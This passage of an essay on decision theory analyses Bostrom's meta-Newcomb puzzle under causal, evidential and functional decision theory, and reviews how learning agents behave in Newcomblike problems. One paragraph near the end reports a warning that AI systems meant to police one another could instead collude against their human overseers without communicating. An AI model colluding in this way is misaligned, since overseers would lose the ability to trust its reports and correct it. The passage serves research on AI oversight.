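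CDT doesn't allow you to hold the announcement fixed while you compare your options. If you did, you would reach EDT's verdict and the loop would disappear. But you would be treating the truth of the announcement as beyond your control, when you could make it false by choosing the other option.

### The price of stability

Even if CDT never gives bad advice in Bostrom's puzzle, you may still object that its advice changes. As Gallow puts it, if a theory permits you to do something, it shouldn't withdraw the permission as soon as you use it. A stable theory, in Gallow's sense, ranks your options using only the value of each outcome and the probability of each state given each act, so the ranking doesn't depend on how likely you think you are to choose each option.

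Gallow proves that any plausible theory of this kind must give up a causal version of the Sure Thing Principle. According to the principle, when your choice doesn't affect whether an event happens, and two options are equally rational if it doesn't happen, you can compare the options as if the event were certain. For example, when deciding whether to take a bet that pays out only if the world survives the night, you can ignore the possibility that the world ends.

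The proof uses a small example in which the special state has, say, a 10% chance. In that state, option A yields 1 and option B yields 0. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has ensured that the option you choose yields 0 and the other would have yielded 1.

1. Outside the special state, A and B are mirror images, so a stable theory must rank them equally. Inside it, A is better. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall.
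2. If you choose A, the expected values of A and B are 0.1 and 0.9. If you choose B, they are 1 and 0.
3. For someone neutral about risk, the principle also implies that you can add the same number to both values in a pair, or multiply both by the same positive number, without changing which option is more rational.
4. Subtract 0.1 from each value in the first pair and multiply by 1.25. The pair becomes 0 and 1, the mirror image of the second pair, so A and B must be equally rational after all. This contradicts step 1.

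The proof assumes that a stable theory treats known and expected amounts alike for people who are neutral about risk, and that it never recommends an option whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. Both assumptions are hard to reject. Orthodox CDT satisfies the Sure Thing Principle but is unstable, while EDT is stable but violates the principle. Skyrms's and Joyce's theories don't count as stable, because their advice can depend on where your deliberation starts, but Gallow notes that they violate the principle too. A theory whose advice never changes as you make up your mind, in Bostrom's puzzle or any other decision, has to violate the Sure Thing Principle.

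## What would functional decision theory do, and does the puzzle matter for AI agents?

The loop in Bostrom's puzzle arises because a causal theorist holds an early Predictor's forecast fixed when she imagines changing her choice. Functional decision theory (FDT) drops that assumption. An agent using FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT as a rival to both EDT and CDT in *Functional Decision Theory*. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory behind safe AI.

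FDT grew out of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in a long 2010 manuscript that opens with four problems, including Bostrom's puzzle. The forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the core of the older theory, which is roughly to choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you are carrying out.

### Two calculators

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both results "subjunctively depend" on the function that the calculators compute. A coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, is not subjunctive dependence, because buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other.

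A predictor who models your reasoning is like the second calculator. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT reasons like this:

1. The predictor has an accurate model of the procedure I am now using to choose.
2. If the procedure's output is "one box", I take one box, and there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B. That is worth $990,000.
3. If its output is "both boxes", I take both, and there is only a 1% chance that box B is full. That is worth $11,000.
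4. So the output should be "one box".

EDT gives the same two values. It differs from FDT when a correlation doesn't come from anyone modelling you. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Under the simplest version of EDT you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. Under FDT you may as well smoke, since the lesion does the same harm whatever your decision procedure outputs.

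Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories as expected values of different things. Here V is the value of the outcome, and "do" means setting a variable, letting its effects follow and leaving everything else alone:

EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(output of my procedure = a))

A follower of FDT doesn't waver even when she is sure that she will one-box and that box B is probably full. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her procedure having a different output, and therefore box B probably being empty. The post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* suggests that timeless decision theory may need this kind of supposition anyway, to stop a procedure from endlessly modelling its own output to decide what that output should be.

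### FDT and Bostrom's boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss Bostrom's puzzle in their paper, so this analysis applies their definition of functional decision theory to it. It assumes that a Predictor who moves before you choose models your decision procedure and is 99% reliable, and that a different output from your procedure would not have changed when he moves.

| | Take box B only | Take both boxes |
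|---|---|---|
| Predictor is late | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor was early | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing earns $999,000 more than two-boxing if Predictor moves after you choose, and $979,000 more if he moved before. Your credence about his timing may still change as you deliberate, but one-boxing is better either way, so your deliberation doesn't loop.

This depends on how an early Predictor makes his forecasts. Suppose he only asks what you studied at university, like one of the predictors in Neal's examples. His forecast is then more like the lesion than like a second calculator, and under FDT you should treat the contents of box B as fixed, as you would under CDT. The timing therefore matters again, and the loop can return if the announcement changes your credence about when he makes his forecast. Bostrom says that Predictor has an excellent record but doesn't say how he achieved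 it.

### Would Metapredictor have said the same thing?

The table also leaves out Metapredictor's announcement. Suppose you take only box B and Predictor moved early. If your procedure's output had been "both boxes" and Predictor had still moved early, the announcement would have been false. So if we imagine a different output, we must also imagine different timing or a different announcement.

The closest case in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is a blackmail letter. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true and sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. EDT recommends paying, because paying is a sure sign that you have no termites. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. Followers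 of CDT think they would still have received the letter if they had paid. Followers of FDT think they would not have, because whether the predictor sends the letter depends on their decision procedure, while whether the house has termites does not.

Like the termites, Predictor's timing seems not to depend on how you choose, since nothing in Bostrom's story links the two. If so, a different choice would have meant a different announcement. Suppose that Metapredictor makes his announcement whenever it would be true and otherwise stays silent, that Predictor is equally likely to be early or late, and that he is right 99% of the time when he is early. Someone who always one-boxes hears the announcement only when Predictor is early, and averages $995,000 overall. Someone who always two-boxes hears it only when Predictor is late, and averages $6,000. Whatever you do when Metapredictor is silent,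 one-boxing after the announcement raises your average by at least $489,500.

If we hold the announcement fixed and let the timing vary with your choice, we get EDT's figures of $990,000 and $1,000. A follower of FDT can therefore be sure that she should take one box even if she is unsure what Metapredictor would have said.

### Imagining the impossible

If your decision procedure outputs "one box" for a given input, that is a fact of logic, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. FDT asks you to suppose that the procedure had a different output, which is impossible, and nobody has a good general account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula requires a diagram of everything that depends on your procedure's output, and they don't know how to work one out from observation.

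Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, treats these suppositions as a problem for FDT and argues that causal dependence is the right kind after all. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may turn out to be contradictory. People can also often tell when someone is predicting them, and take that into account. These examples give some reason to think that a method for reasoning about such suppositions exists, but they don't help with borderline cases, such as a Predictor who has a rough idea of how you think and fills in the rest from statistics.

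Bostrom's puzzle may not need impossible suppositions. Barnett proposes amending CDT to evaluate policies, because predictors respond to them. If an early Predictor examined your brain, giving you a different policy before the examination would have changed his forecast through ordinary causation.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) helps clarify which parts of FDT produce its recommendations. It sorts decision theories by which variables an agent conditions on and which the agent imagines setting. Its graph of Newcomb's problem has one variable for the act and another for the decision rule behind it, and the predictor's forecast depends on the rule. A CDT agent imagines setting the act, which leaves the forecast unchanged, while an FDT agent imagines setting the rule, which changes both the act and the forecast. The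 paper needs a logical notion of causation only for cases like a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code, where physically altering your own program would leave the twin's unchanged.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, the agent also doesn't condition on what she has observed. This leads to some strange advice. Even if both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent and you could see the million, you should leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer whose computer program will do you $1,000,000 of damage unless you pay her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that you will pay, and she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. Under FDT you should refuse even after receiving her demand, because people who refuse lose $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for people who pay.

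Yudkowsky and Soares admit these conclusions are odd, but think a theory whose followers do better on average has the stronger claim to be rational. I doubt this will persuade anyone who has received the demand and is about to lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Bostrom's one-boxer never has to make such a painful choice, because she can't see into box B.

They also claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, roughly one in which your results depend only on what you do in it, but they have no formal definition of fairness. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander proposes measuring how well people would do if everyone had to follow a given theory, perhaps because of their education. If the education came before Predictor's forecast,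 this measure would favour one-boxing in Bostrom's puzzle, by the same $995,000 to $6,000. Causal theorists could accept those figures and still deny that they determine what you should do once the education is over and Predictor may have moved.

### Predicting a program

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or nearly perfect predictors, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems might meet them often, because others can copy or inspect an AI system's code and model weights. You can often predict what a program will do by running a copy of it on the same input.

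For AI agents, Predictor's two ways of working look fairly ordinary. A developer might test a copy of an agent and decide in advance what to let the agent do, or might watch the agent itself and decide afterwards. The agent may not know which. Even Metapredictor is conceivable, though he would need to know which method the developer was using, run a copy of the agent on his announcement, and make the announcement only if it turned out true.

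This works only if the copy reaches a decision, and a program that follows CDT needs some way out of the loop. Yudkowsky and Soares list four things the agent can do in Death in Damascus. It can keep a false belief about what it will do, deliberate forever, give up after a set number of rounds, or randomise. Giving up would be a bizarre policy in Bostrom's puzzle, because if the program switches each round from being sure of one choice to being sure of the other, an odd or even number of rounds decides whether it averages $990,000 or gets $1,000.

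The theory an AI system follows also matters for a more practical reason. Some safety proposals rely on several AI systems to police one another, in the hope that each will do best by reporting the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems following some decision theories could instead cooperate with one another and collude against the people overseeing them. Two identical systems that reasoned as EDT or FDT recommends in the twin prisoner's dilemma might collude without communicating.

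### What learning agents do

Most AI systems have no decision theory written into them, so researchers have also asked what agents learn to do. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error. These agents estimate how much reward each act brings and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each option. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10, and one that always two-boxes earns 5. But whatever the agent's policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, and has explored enough, the policy must be ratifiable. Here, that policy is to always two-box, so the agent earns half of what it could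 have.

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), simple learning agents facing Newcomb's problem learned to make the choice with the highest expected utility, which the paper contrasts with a causal approach. The way the prediction works may explain the difference. As Bell and colleagues note, if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem in which one-boxing brings more reward.

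The same distinction matters for a learning agent that plays Bostrom's game many times. If Metapredictor is always right about the act, the agent gets $1,000 whenever it takes both boxes and an average of $990,000 whenever it takes one. It will learn to take one box, and no loop will arise.

Now suppose Metapredictor knows only the agent's policy, so that the chance of a late Predictor equals the chance that the agent takes both boxes. This recreates the causal theorist's problem, and neither option is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the policy, though it may involve randomising. In this case, the ratifiable policy is to take both boxes 0.1% of the time.

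The agent may never settle there. A common type of agent picks the act that looks best, except in a small share of rounds when it tries something else. If that share stays at 1%, one-boxing remains ahead by $9,000 and the agent sticks with it. If the share shrinks towards zero, two-boxing eventually looks better, so the agent switches, gets $1,000, and soon switches back. Bell and colleagues' theorems imply that if the frequency of one-boxing settles, it settles at 100%, provided the agent keeps exploring in an even-handed way. In that case, the agent would switch to two-boxing only occasionally.

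Their simulations show that other unstable problems can be worse. In a version of Death in Damascus where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, agents reliably learned this if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But in a game of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, agents kept shifting between moves. And if rewards change abruptly with the policy, there may be no ratifiable policy. Bostrom's game would be like this if Predictor were late exactly when the agent was more likely than not to take both boxes, because no amount of randomising would then make the two options equally good.

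An agent can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by evaluating whole policies, much as FDT recommends. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. They put $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and two-boxed below that. The agent had nothing to learn, because it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. A line of algebra gives the same threshold.

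None of these experiments used Bostrom's puzzle or tested a language model. We also can't use Bell and colleagues' theorems to predict how a language model would answer the puzzle, because they apply only to agents that learn a value for each act.
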